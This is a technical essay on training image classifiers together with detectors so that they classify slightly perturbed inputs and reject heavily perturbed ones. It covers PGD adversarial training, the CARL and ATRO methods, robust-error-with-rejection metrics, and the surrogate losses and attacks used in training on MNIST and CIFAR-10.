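# Training a classifier and a detector together to classify small adversarial perturbations and reject large ones

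## Adversarial inputs and classifiers that may decline to answer

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Neural networks that classify images are very vulnerable to such changes, and known defences reduce the problem but do not remove it. One family of defences allows the system to return no class. Researchers train the classifier together with a detector, which determines when the system does this. They hope the system will classify slightly altered inputs correctly and reject inputs altered too heavily to classify correctly. Nearly all the evidence comes from small image data sets, mainly MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and how much of it carries over to other kinds of input is mostly an open question.

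The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time. They computed whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would increase the network's error, then moved every value in that direction by the same amount, which corresponded to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. The two pictures look the same to a human. The effect does not require a digital file, since OpenAI shows a printed and re-photographed picture of a washer that a classifier labelled as a safe.

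Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose part of a network responds roughly linearly to its input, with weights $w$. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ input values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the response changes by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A photograph has many thousands of values, so shifts too small to see add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

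### Norms and budgets

To say what an attacker may do, researchers fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest distance by which the attacker may move an input, and a norm in which to measure that distance. For a perturbation $\delta$ the two common choices are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ can change every pixel at once by up to $\varepsilon$. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed inputs, so an ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels. For a 28 × 28 MNIST digit with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows an attacker to turn a single pixel from black to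 white or shift all 784 pixels by about 0.036 each.

The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. The MNIST budget can be about ten times larger because an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, so people can still read a digit after quite large changes to every pixel. However, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, which leaves no information for a classifier to use. A budget of 0.3 on MNIST is therefore a rough stand-in for changes that should not alter the right answer, even though a person can easily see a perturbation of that size.

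### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

Here $x$ is a clean (unperturbed) input, $y$ its correct class, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the training loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, training alternates between the two. An attack perturbs each image in a batch, then an ordinary gradient step updates the weights using the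 perturbed images.

For the inner problem the usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back within the budget, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. With an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The repetition matters because the networks they trained with a single large step, the method behind the panda, resisted that attack but had no robustness against PGD.

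PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, and the case for it is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary classifiers, and adding a detector changes the loss surface that the attack searches.

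Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. CIFAR-10 was much harder, with 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under attack. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images. As of 2023, even the best adversarially trained models still struggled to pass 67% under attack on CIFAR-10, according to *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023). An attacker could therefore make the best models misclassify about a third of the images, which is the main reason for letting a classifier decline to answer.

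### The option to reject

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than adversarial examples. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions to find the best recognition system. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the resulting rule as rejecting whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold $1-\lambda$. This rule follows if a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0, and a rejection $\lambda$. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so rejecting has a lower expected loss exactly when $p < 1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the machine should answer only when $p$ is at least 0.9.

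Rejecting an input helps only when declining to answer does less harm than answering wrongly, which is true in some uses. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, give driving and medical diagnosis as examples. A self-driving car that meets an object it cannot identify can avoid it, come to a controlled stop or hand over to a person, and a diagnostic system can ask for further tests. To do this, the systems only need to detect that their own answers are unreliable. Rejection reduces coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) observe in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that a system can nearly always raise its accuracy by answering less often, but is useless if it hardly ever answers.

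Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject an input: ambiguity, where the model cannot tell the classes apart, and novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. They classify adversarial inputs as novel. This seems an imperfect fit, since an adversarial input is by construction very close to a familiar one and has often just crossed a boundary between two classes.

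Chow's rule also fails on these inputs if the probabilities come from an ordinary network. The altered panda was classified with 99.3% confidence, so even a 99% threshold would have accepted it. Similarly, one network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. A useful detector therefore has to rely on something other than this confidence, or the network has to be trained so that its confidence is a better indication of whether to reject an input.

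A classifier together with its detector is a selective classifier. Its output is either a class or the symbol ⊥, for "reject". The classifier without the reject option is the base classifier. In the work on adversarial inputs the detector takes one of three forms:

- An extra output. A network for ten classes gets an eleventh output, and the system rejects when that output has the highest probability.
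- A score with a threshold. The system computes a number for each input, such as the network's confidence or a separate estimate that someone has tampered with the input, and rejects when the number is on the wrong side of a cut-off. The operator can move the cut-off later without retraining.
- A test run on the input. Laidlaw and Feizi's simplest method attacks each incoming image with PGD within a small radius and rejects the image if its label changes, on the view that most adversarial inputs have barely crossed a boundary. This needs no new network, but every answer costs an attack.

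### From attached detectors to joint training

The early detectors were added to existing classifiers. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, to 91.3% accuracy on clean images, and then froze its weights. They made one adversarial copy of every training image and trained a small side network, which branched off from a middle layer, to output the probability that an input was adversarial. On an equal mix of clean and attacked images, the detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier below 30% accuracy. Metzen and colleagues intended the detector as an alarm, which a face-recognition system, for example, could use to call in a person. It did not make the classifier any better at labelling perturbed images correctly.

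Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, built the detector into the classifier. They attacked an initial model, labeled all the resulting adversarial inputs "outlier", and trained a new model with that extra class on batches of two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial inputs. This lowered clean accuracy on MNIST by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

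Grosse and colleagues trained their model to reject every adversarial input, yet it classified some of the mildest ones correctly. This was an early hint that a model could classify small perturbations and reject large ones, which later work pursued deliberately. When they transferred attacks from a second model, a perturbation of 0.1 on MNIST led to the right digit in 42.67% of cases, to rejection in 55.72% and to an error in 1.61%. At 0.275 the model rejected everything. On medical data from blood serum, a simple model gave the right class for 84.6% of inputs at the smallest perturbation and 9.3% at the largest. The hint was weak, because more than half of the mild MNIST perturbations still led to rejection, and when attacks targeted the defended model directly with a perturbation of 0.2, only 0.2% of its answers were right. Stronger attacks also soon got past the early detectors.

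There was already an argument outside the adversarial setting for training the classifier and the detector together from the start. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a classifier trained before the reject rule is added doesn't benefit from the system's later refusals, so some of its training is wasted on inputs for which nobody will see its answer. Joint training avoids this waste, but it requires a purpose-built algorithm, more computation and, often, a full retraining whenever someone wants a different rejection rate.

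Adversarial inputs give a further reason to allow rejection. A robust classifier without a reject option must give the right class throughout the budget around each training image, so its boundary has to weave between neighbouring images of different classes. Mądry and colleagues found that this takes a much larger network than ordinary classification does, and that small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class. Laidlaw and Feizi reasoned that a reject region could fill the space between classes and leave a simpler boundary to learn. Their method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains a single network with an extra reject output. On clean images, the loss rewards only the correct class. On perturbed images, it is low if the network puts its probability on either the correct class or rejection. A weight $\lambda$ (unrelated to Chow's)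 sets how much the perturbed images count. The next year, *ATRO* (adversarial training with a rejection option, 2020) applied the same principle to a classifier and a separate rejection function.

Laidlaw and Feizi compared CARL with their own simpler method, the PGD test on top of an adversarially trained classifier. On MNIST, CARL cut the share of inputs that an attacker could get both accepted and misclassified by more than half, with no more errors or rejections on clean digits. On CIFAR-10 the gain was small. One CARL network classified 64.4% of clean images correctly and left 28.2% open to attack, compared with 62.9% and 29.2% for the simpler method at a comparable setting. However, CARL was tested against six attacks and the simpler method against only one, and CARL doesn't need to run an attack at the time of use. Both methods still handled clean images poorly, and that CARL network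 rejected 34.3% of them.

Laidlaw and Feizi count it as an error to reject a clean image but not to reject a perturbed one, however slight the perturbation. Chen and colleagues objected that rejecting a barely altered speed-limit sign still has a downside, since a person may have to step in. In a 2021 workshop paper and again in 2023, they stated a stricter aim, that a selective classifier should accept and correctly classify images with small perturbations and may reject images with larger ones when it cannot classify them.

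## Deciding which rejections count as errors

Given an attacked image, a selective classifier can return the right class, a wrong class or ⊥ (rejection). Researchers agree on how to score the first two but not on how to score ⊥. Their choice affects training as well as the reported results, because most training losses in this field are smooth approximations of the error the researchers chose to count.

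### Robust error and free rejection

The standard measure is the *robust error*, the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the budget gives anything but the right class:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr\big[\,f(x') \neq y \ \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x\,\big].$$

The probability is over clean inputs $x$ with correct class $y$, and in practice it is measured as a fraction of a test set. Since ⊥ is never the correct class, every rejection within the budget counts as an error. Rejecting an input that the base classifier would have got right adds an error, and rejecting one it would have got wrong doesn't remove the error, so adding a detector can never lower the base classifier's robust error.

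Most work on rejection uses a more forgiving measure, the *robust error with detection*. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines it in a form equivalent to

$$R^{\mathrm{det}}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr\big[\,f(x) \neq y, \ \text{ or } f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x\,\big].$$

The attacker now succeeds only if the system accepts a wrong answer. Rejecting a perturbed input doesn't count as an error, but rejecting a clean one still does, as it did when Laidlaw and Feizi scored CARL. Tramèr notes that without this condition on clean inputs, a system that rejected everything would have an error of zero.

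If rejecting a perturbed input never counts as an error, a system can improve its score by refusing inputs it could have classified. When the base classifier gets an image right under every perturbation within the budget, a detector that refuses every perturbed copy makes the system less useful, but the image still counts as a success. If an attacker can get the image misclassified, refusing all of its perturbed copies turns a failure into a success. Extra refusals of perturbed inputs therefore never lower the score, and a system could get a perfect score by classifying clean images correctly and refusing every perturbed image, however small the perturbation.

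CCAT trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on perturbed inputs. When Chen and colleagues tested it on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.4, its robust error with detection was only 24.5%, but for 99.3% of test images it rejected some perturbation no larger than 0.02. An attacker who only wanted to stop the system from answering could therefore succeed on almost every image with a twentieth of the allowed perturbation.

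Allowing a system to reject perturbed inputs without penalty is defensible in some uses. If a perturbation can only come from someone tampering with the input, as in Metzen and colleagues' face-recognition alarm example, the operator may well prefer rejection over a correct classification. It is harder to defend when the rejection harms someone other than the attacker, as with the speed-limit sign.

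### A radius inside which rejection is an error

Chen and colleagues proposed a measure that covers both of these definitions and everything in between. They choose a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and count rejection as an error for perturbations up to $\alpha\varepsilon$, but not beyond. The *robust error with rejection at α* is

$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(f,\alpha) = \Pr\big[\,f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } \alpha\varepsilon, \ \text{ or } f(x'') \notin \{y,\bot\} \text{ for some } x'' \text{ within } \varepsilon\,\big].$$

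An image counts as a failure if the attacker can find either a perturbation of at most $\alpha\varepsilon$ that the system rejects, or a perturbation anywhere in the full budget that it accepts and misclassifies. A tester has to search for the first kind with an inner attack and the second with an outer attack.

At $\alpha = 1$, the two radii coincide, every rejection is an error, and the measure equals the robust error. At $\alpha = 0$, the inner radius is zero, so a rejection is an error only on the clean input, and the measure equals the robust error with detection. The value of $\alpha$ doesn't affect the measure for a classifier that never rejects.

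The pixel change that a given $\alpha$ allows depends on the budget. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, $\alpha = 0.1$ covers changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it covers changes of up to 0.8/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit colour value, so an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file could not change the picture at all within that radius. Chen and colleagues let their attacks make changes smaller than one step, so their CIFAR-10 results at $\alpha = 0.1$ are still informative, but they are weak evidence about perturbations that can be saved to a file.

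Plotting $1 - R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(f,\alpha)$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives the *robustness curve*. The curve never rises as $\alpha$ grows, because a larger inner radius includes more perturbations whose rejection counts as an error. The total drop from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ is the share of images for which the system accepts and correctly classifies the clean version and never misclassifies a perturbed copy, but rejects at least one.

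### Charging for a rejection by distance

A single value of $\alpha$ draws a sharp line between rejections that count fully and rejections that do not count at all. Many users would want something more gradual. Chen and colleagues describe a user's costs with a *rejection loss* $\ell(r)$, which gives the cost of rejecting an input at distance $r$ from its clean original, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a misclassification costs 1. In keeping with their stricter aim, they concentrate on losses that never rise with distance, and they use two families:

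$$\text{step:}\quad \ell(r) = \begin{cases}1 & r \le \alpha_0\varepsilon\\ 0 & r > \alpha_0\varepsilon\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{ramp:}\quad \ell(r) = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^t.$$

The penalty for a rejection at $0.3\varepsilon$ is 0.7 with the linear ramp ($t = 1$), 0.49 with $t = 2$ and about 0.24 with $t = 4$, so a larger $t$ reduces the penalty for rejection.

The *total robust loss* is the average of the worst cost that an attacker can cause within the budget:

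$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} c(x')\Big], \qquad c(x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x') = y,\\ \ell(\|x'-x\|) & \text{if } f(x') = \bot,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When $\ell$ never increases with distance, the attacker's best move against each image is to use a perturbation that gets a wrong answer accepted, if one exists, which gives a loss of 1. Otherwise, it is to use the smallest perturbation that the system rejects, since no other rejection gives a higher loss. If the system rejects no perturbation either, the loss is 0.

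Some papers use a rejection penalty that does not fall with distance. *ATRO* gives every rejection a fixed penalty $c$ between 0 and 1/2, whether the input is clean or perturbed. The upper limit is 1/2 because random guessing between two classes has an average penalty of 1/2, so above that limit guessing would be better than rejecting. At $c = 0$ the system could reject everything without penalty. Chen and colleagues mistakenly list *ATRO* among the studies that never penalize rejecting perturbed inputs. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) also uses a fixed penalty, $d$, in its analysis of two-class linear classifiers. The penalty for an input is 1 if an attacker can get it misclassified and $d$ if the attacker can only get it rejected.

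A fixed penalty for rejection makes sense if a person has to look at each rejected image, because the review takes about the same time however far the attacker moved the pixels. But since the penalty is the same for small and large perturbations, it cannot express the aim of classifying the small ones and rejecting the large ones.

### Why one curve serves users with different costs

The person who tests a classifier often does not know what a rejection will cost the people who use it. Chen and colleagues show that this matters less than one might expect. Write $s(\alpha)$ for the robust error with rejection at $\alpha$. Suppose the rejection loss never rises with distance, is differentiable almost everywhere, equals 1 at distance 0 and equals 0 at distance $\varepsilon$. Then

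$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell) = -\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\, d\ell(\alpha\varepsilon).$$

The proof groups the images by the distance at which the system first rejects them. A share $s(0)$ of the images fail at $\alpha = 0$, and each has a loss of 1. Images first rejected at distance $\alpha\varepsilon$ increase $s$ by their share, and each has a loss of $\ell(\alpha\varepsilon)$. The total is therefore $s(0) + \int_0^1 \ell(\alpha\varepsilon)\,ds(\alpha)$, and integration by parts gives the formula above.

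The formula is a weighted average. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the rejection loss falls from 1 to 0, and the weight on each stretch of the error curve is the amount by which the loss falls there. A step loss falls all at once at $\alpha_0$, so its total robust loss is simply $s(\alpha_0)$. (The step has no ordinary derivative at its jump, but the same answer follows directly from the definitions.) For a ramp the formula becomes

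$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell) = t\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\, d\alpha,$$

which for $t = 1$ is the plain area under the error curve.

The tester attacks every test image at a range of radii, which takes the most computation but only has to be done once, and each user then applies their own weights to the result. Users can also compare some systems without agreeing on a rejection loss. If one system's robustness curve is never below another's, that system is at least as good under every rejection loss that meets the conditions. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the user's weights.

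### A worked example

Suppose a tester attacks 100 images and sorts the results into the five groups in this table. The last three columns give the loss for each image under a step loss ($\alpha_0 = 0.1$), a linear ramp loss and a squared ramp loss.

| Images | Worst that an attacker can do within ε | Step at 0.1 | Linear ramp | Squared ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Get a wrong answer accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
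| 4 | Nothing needed: the system rejects the clean image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | Get a rejection, at 0.3ε or more | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 10 | Get a rejection, at 0.8ε or more | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 50 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.24** | **0.372** | **0.322** |

The robust error with rejection starts at 0.24, because 24 images fail even when rejecting a perturbed input doesn't count as an error. It rises to 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and to 0.50 at $\alpha = 0.8$, so the robustness curve starts at 0.76 and drops to 0.60 and then 0.50. The area under the error curve is $0.3 \times 0.24 + 0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.372$, the same as the average in the linear-ramp column. The squared ramp weights the same three errors by 0.51, 0.45 and 0.04, which gives about 0.322.

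Suppose an alternative classifier has no reject option, and an attacker can fool it on 35 of the 100 images. Its curve is flat, and its total robust loss is 0.35 under any rejection loss. This makes it a better choice than the selective classifier under the linear ramp, but not under the squared ramp or the step.

In practice a tester measures the curve at only a few points. Chen and colleagues used ten values of $\alpha$, the last three being 0.3, 0.5 and 1, and joined them with straight lines. Doing the same here would change 0.372 to 0.381. The error is small, but half the weight of a linear ramp falls between 0.5 and 1, where they took no measurements, so I would trust figures for a ramp less than those for a step.

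The condition that is easiest to overlook is that the rejection loss equals 1 at distance 0. It makes refusing a clean image exactly as bad as misclassifying it, which sits oddly with the usual reason for having a reject option. Chen and colleagues also prove a more general formula, which needs only a loss that never rises and a mild continuity condition on the curve:

$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell) = s(0) + (\ell(0)-1)\,p_{\mathrm{rej}} + \int_0^1 \ell(\alpha\varepsilon)\, ds(\alpha).$$

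Here $p_{\mathrm{rej}}$ is the share of images that the system rejects when they are clean and that no attacker can get misclassified, which is 0.04 in the example. If every rejection has a fixed loss of 0.25, as in *ATRO*, the average loss is $0.24 - 0.75 \times 0.04 + 0.25 \times 0.26 = 0.275$. Counting directly gives the same answer, with 20 images at a loss of 1 and 30 at 0.25. A tester who wants to serve such users has to publish $p_{\mathrm{rej}}$ along with the curve, because the curve does not separate those 4 rejected images from the 20 misclassified ones.

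### What distance leaves out

The rejection loss depends on the distance between a perturbed input and its clean original. Researchers have the originals during training and testing, so they can use the loss to train a system or score it. A deployed system receives only the input, so it cannot use the loss to decide when to reject. The same image could be a heavily perturbed copy of one original, a lightly perturbed copy of another, or a clean but unusual input, and the system has to treat all of these alike. The total robust loss assumes an attacker behind every input, so an operator who expects few attacks also needs the clean accuracy and clean rejection rate.

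Norm distance is also a crude measure of how hard an input is to classify. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to MNIST images that alter the digit people see. They made some automatically, by moving a digit towards a similar one from another class, and edited others by hand. They showed the results to 40 people and counted a label as changed when at least 70% agreed on a new digit. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the label changed for 21% of the automatic examples and 26% of the handmade ones. Within a budget of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

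When a perturbation changes the digit people see, all the error definitions above still take the original digit as the right answer, so a system that returns the new digit makes an error. Rejecting the image seems sensible. The plain robust error counts that rejection as an error too, but the robust error with rejection does not if the perturbation is larger than $\alpha\varepsilon$. This is a decent argument for penalizing rejections only lightly near the edge of the budget.

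The same problem exists on CIFAR-10, though the evidence is weaker. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model that classified 73.71% of test images correctly under attack at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified. By the team's criteria, 727 of these, about 7% of the whole test set, no longer fitted their original label. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed an object of another class. The exact share is uncertain because there were so few raters, most of them from the team.

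Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest perturbation that would change a particular image's true class. Measuring each perturbation against this distance might repair the scheme, but finding the distance requires human judgement for every image. Replacing the norm with a better measure of similarity looks no easier. They prove that a distance that always puts inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

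Finally, the appropriate loss for a rejection may depend on the input, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Failing to read a stop sign is worse than failing to read a parking notice, however large the perturbation. Reweighting the curve cannot account for this, because the curve does not show which images failed at which distance. The tester would have to record that for each image. If the 16 images that the system first rejects at $0.3\varepsilon$ in the example were all stop signs, and rejecting a stop sign always counted as a loss of 1, the total robust loss under the linear ramp would rise from 0.372 to 0.42.

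## Training a network with a reject output or a rejection score

A count of errors has no useful gradient, so researchers train on smooth approximations of it, called surrogate losses. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. It is a poor surrogate when rejecting a perturbed image is acceptable, because it is high whenever the network rejects one. The methods below replace or supplement cross-entropy, but none accounts for the size of the perturbation.

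### An extra output for rejection

Write $p_a$ for the probability of CARL's extra reject output ("a" for abstain). Laidlaw and Feizi looked for a loss on perturbed images that approaches zero when either $p_y$ or $p_a$ approaches 1, and grows without limit when both approach zero. They tried a sum and a product:

$$\ell_{+} = -\log(p_y + p_a), \qquad\qquad \ell_{\times} = (-\log p_y)(-\log p_a).$$

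Suppose a perturbed image has $p_y = 0.1$ and $p_a = 0.6$, and the wrong classes share the remaining 0.3. The system rejects the image, which CARL allows. Cross-entropy is 2.30, about as high as for a ten-class network guessing at random. The sum loss is 0.36 and the product loss is 1.18.

The full training loss for a clean image $x$ with a perturbed copy $\tilde x$ is

$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \lambda\,\ell(\tilde x) \;+\; \eta\,\big\|\nabla_x\big(z_y(x) - \max_{i\neq y} z_i(x)\big)\big\|_1,$$

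where $\ell$ is either the sum or the product loss and $z_i$ is the network's raw score for output $i$, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image. A larger weight $\lambda$ on the perturbed copy generally leads to more rejections. The last term, with $\eta = 0.02$, discourages a network whose margin between the correct class and the runner-up changes quickly as the pixels change. Laidlaw and Feizi found that it helped on unseen images.

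The sum loss has the same value however the network divides a given total probability between the correct class and rejection, but a small training step raises the score of each in proportion to its current probability. In the example, the gradient has magnitude 0.26 for the reject score and 0.04 for the correct class's score, compared with 0.90 for the correct class's score under cross-entropy. Once a network leans towards rejecting an image, the sum loss mostly strengthens that tendency. Only the clean term favours the correct class over rejection, and it affects slightly perturbed images only indirectly, because a network's outputs usually change little over very small distances.

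The product loss is less lopsided here, with pulls of 0.61 and 0.23, but it can be large even when the network classifies an input correctly with fairly high confidence. If $p_y = 0.9$ and $p_a = 0.001$, the product loss is 0.73, while cross-entropy is 0.11. Strictly, the product loss does not meet the first requirement, because $p_a$ can shrink fast enough to keep the product large while $p_y$ approaches 1. These problems seem to have mattered little in practice, since Laidlaw and Feizi saw no significant difference between the error rates of networks trained with the two losses.

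Nearly all the CARL networks also rejected at least 99.7% of images of pure noise, although training included no such images. The exception was the CIFAR-10 network with the lowest weight on the sum loss, which rejected none.

### A loss with three terms

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, also trained a network with an extra output. They wanted a guarantee that would hold against every perturbation in the budget, and their training uses bounds on the network's outputs in place of an attack. The loss itself does not depend on those bounds, and one can equally well train on it with PGD. It has the form

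$$L = L_{\text{robust}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reject}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{clean}}.$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is cross-entropy on the clean image. $L_{\text{robust}}$ is cross-entropy on the worst perturbed copy, as in adversarial training, so it is high if the network rejects that copy. $L_{\text{reject}}$ is the smaller of a classification loss and a detection loss, again on the worst perturbed copy, so it is low if the network either classifies that copy correctly or rejects it.

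Published descriptions of this middle term differ. In the version that later comparisons have used, each loss leaves the other acceptable output out of the softmax:

$$L_{\text{reject}} = \max_{\|\tilde x - x\|\le\varepsilon} \min\Big\{-\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_a},\; -\log\frac{p_a}{1-p_y}\Big\}.$$

In the example above, the two losses are 1.39 and 0.41, so the minimum is 0.41. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the original paper, uses plain cross-entropies in this term instead. The term becomes $\min\{-\log p_y, -\log p_a\}$, which in the example is $\min\{2.30, 0.51\} = 0.51$.

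The difference grows when the network assigns similar probabilities to the two acceptable outputs. The table compares the losses on four perturbed images.

| $p_y$ | $p_a$ | Wrong classes | Cross-entropy | CARL, sum | CARL, product | Minimum, other output left out | Minimum, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.30 | 0.36 | 1.18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
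| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 8.97 | 2.94 | 3.00 |

In the second row, the attacker has achieved nothing under free rejection, because either the correct class or the reject output wins, and both are acceptable. The plain minimum is still 0.80, the same as cross-entropy. Leaving out the other acceptable output lowers it to 0.20. This version is also closer to Baharlouei and colleagues' condition for success, which requires that for every wrong class, either the correct class or the reject output has a score at least as high. A tie between the two acceptable outputs does not affect this condition.

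CARL has no counterpart to $L_{\text{robust}}$, which is probably a bigger difference between the methods than the form of the minimum. In the first row, if the same perturbation is the worst one for both terms and $\lambda_1 = 1$, the reject term (leaving out the other output) pulls the reject score up by 0.33. The robust term pulls it down by 0.60 and pulls the correct class's score up by 0.90. The net effect is to move the network towards classifying the image, whereas CARL would have moved it further towards rejection. However, the robust term also pulls towards classification on images that the network cannot classify correctly under attack, where rejection would be the sensible outcome.

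Baharlouei and colleagues also tried using several reject outputs. The last layer of a network is linear, so a single reject output scores higher than a given class only on one side of a flat boundary in the space of learned features, and perturbed images from different classes may not all fall on that side. With several reject outputs, the system rejects an image when any of them has the highest score, which allows a more complicated rejection region. Adding outputs did not help by itself, because the network assigned all the perturbed images to a few of them, so Baharlouei and colleagues added a regularization term that spreads the images across the outputs. In principle, an extra layer could achieve the same thing by merging the reject outputs into one, but the bounds that these methods use for their guarantees get looser with every layer.

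### Finding perturbed images to train on

All these losses need a perturbed image that makes the network fail, and finding one is harder with a reject option because the attack also has to keep the reject output low. The obvious approach is to run PGD on the training loss, but when Laidlaw and Feizi did this with CARL's losses, training often failed to converge. The cause was gradient masking, in which the gradients give the attack little or misleading information about where the network fails. A network can then appear robust during training only because the attack misses the perturbations that would make it fail.

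Part of the trouble is probably that the sum loss is almost flat wherever $p_y + p_a$ is close to 1, which is where a well-trained network puts most images. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore attacked the raw scores. Their basic attack maximizes

$$\ell_{\text{abstain}} = \max_{i\notin\{y,a\}} z_i - \max(z_y, z_a),$$

which is positive exactly when a wrong class beats both acceptable outputs. The softmax does not flatten this margin, however confident the network is.

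This was still not enough, because the failures tend to lie in two different places. Some are in narrow gaps between the region of the correct class and the reject region. Others are on the far side of the reject region, and an attack that avoids rejection at every step may never get across. For these, Laidlaw and Feizi used an attack that changes as it runs:

$$\ell_{\text{interp}} = \Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\Big(\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y\Big) + \frac{t}{T}\,\ell_{\text{abstain}},$$

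where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. Early on, the attack counts rejection as just another wrong answer, so it can move into the reject region. Later steps then look for a way out on the other side.

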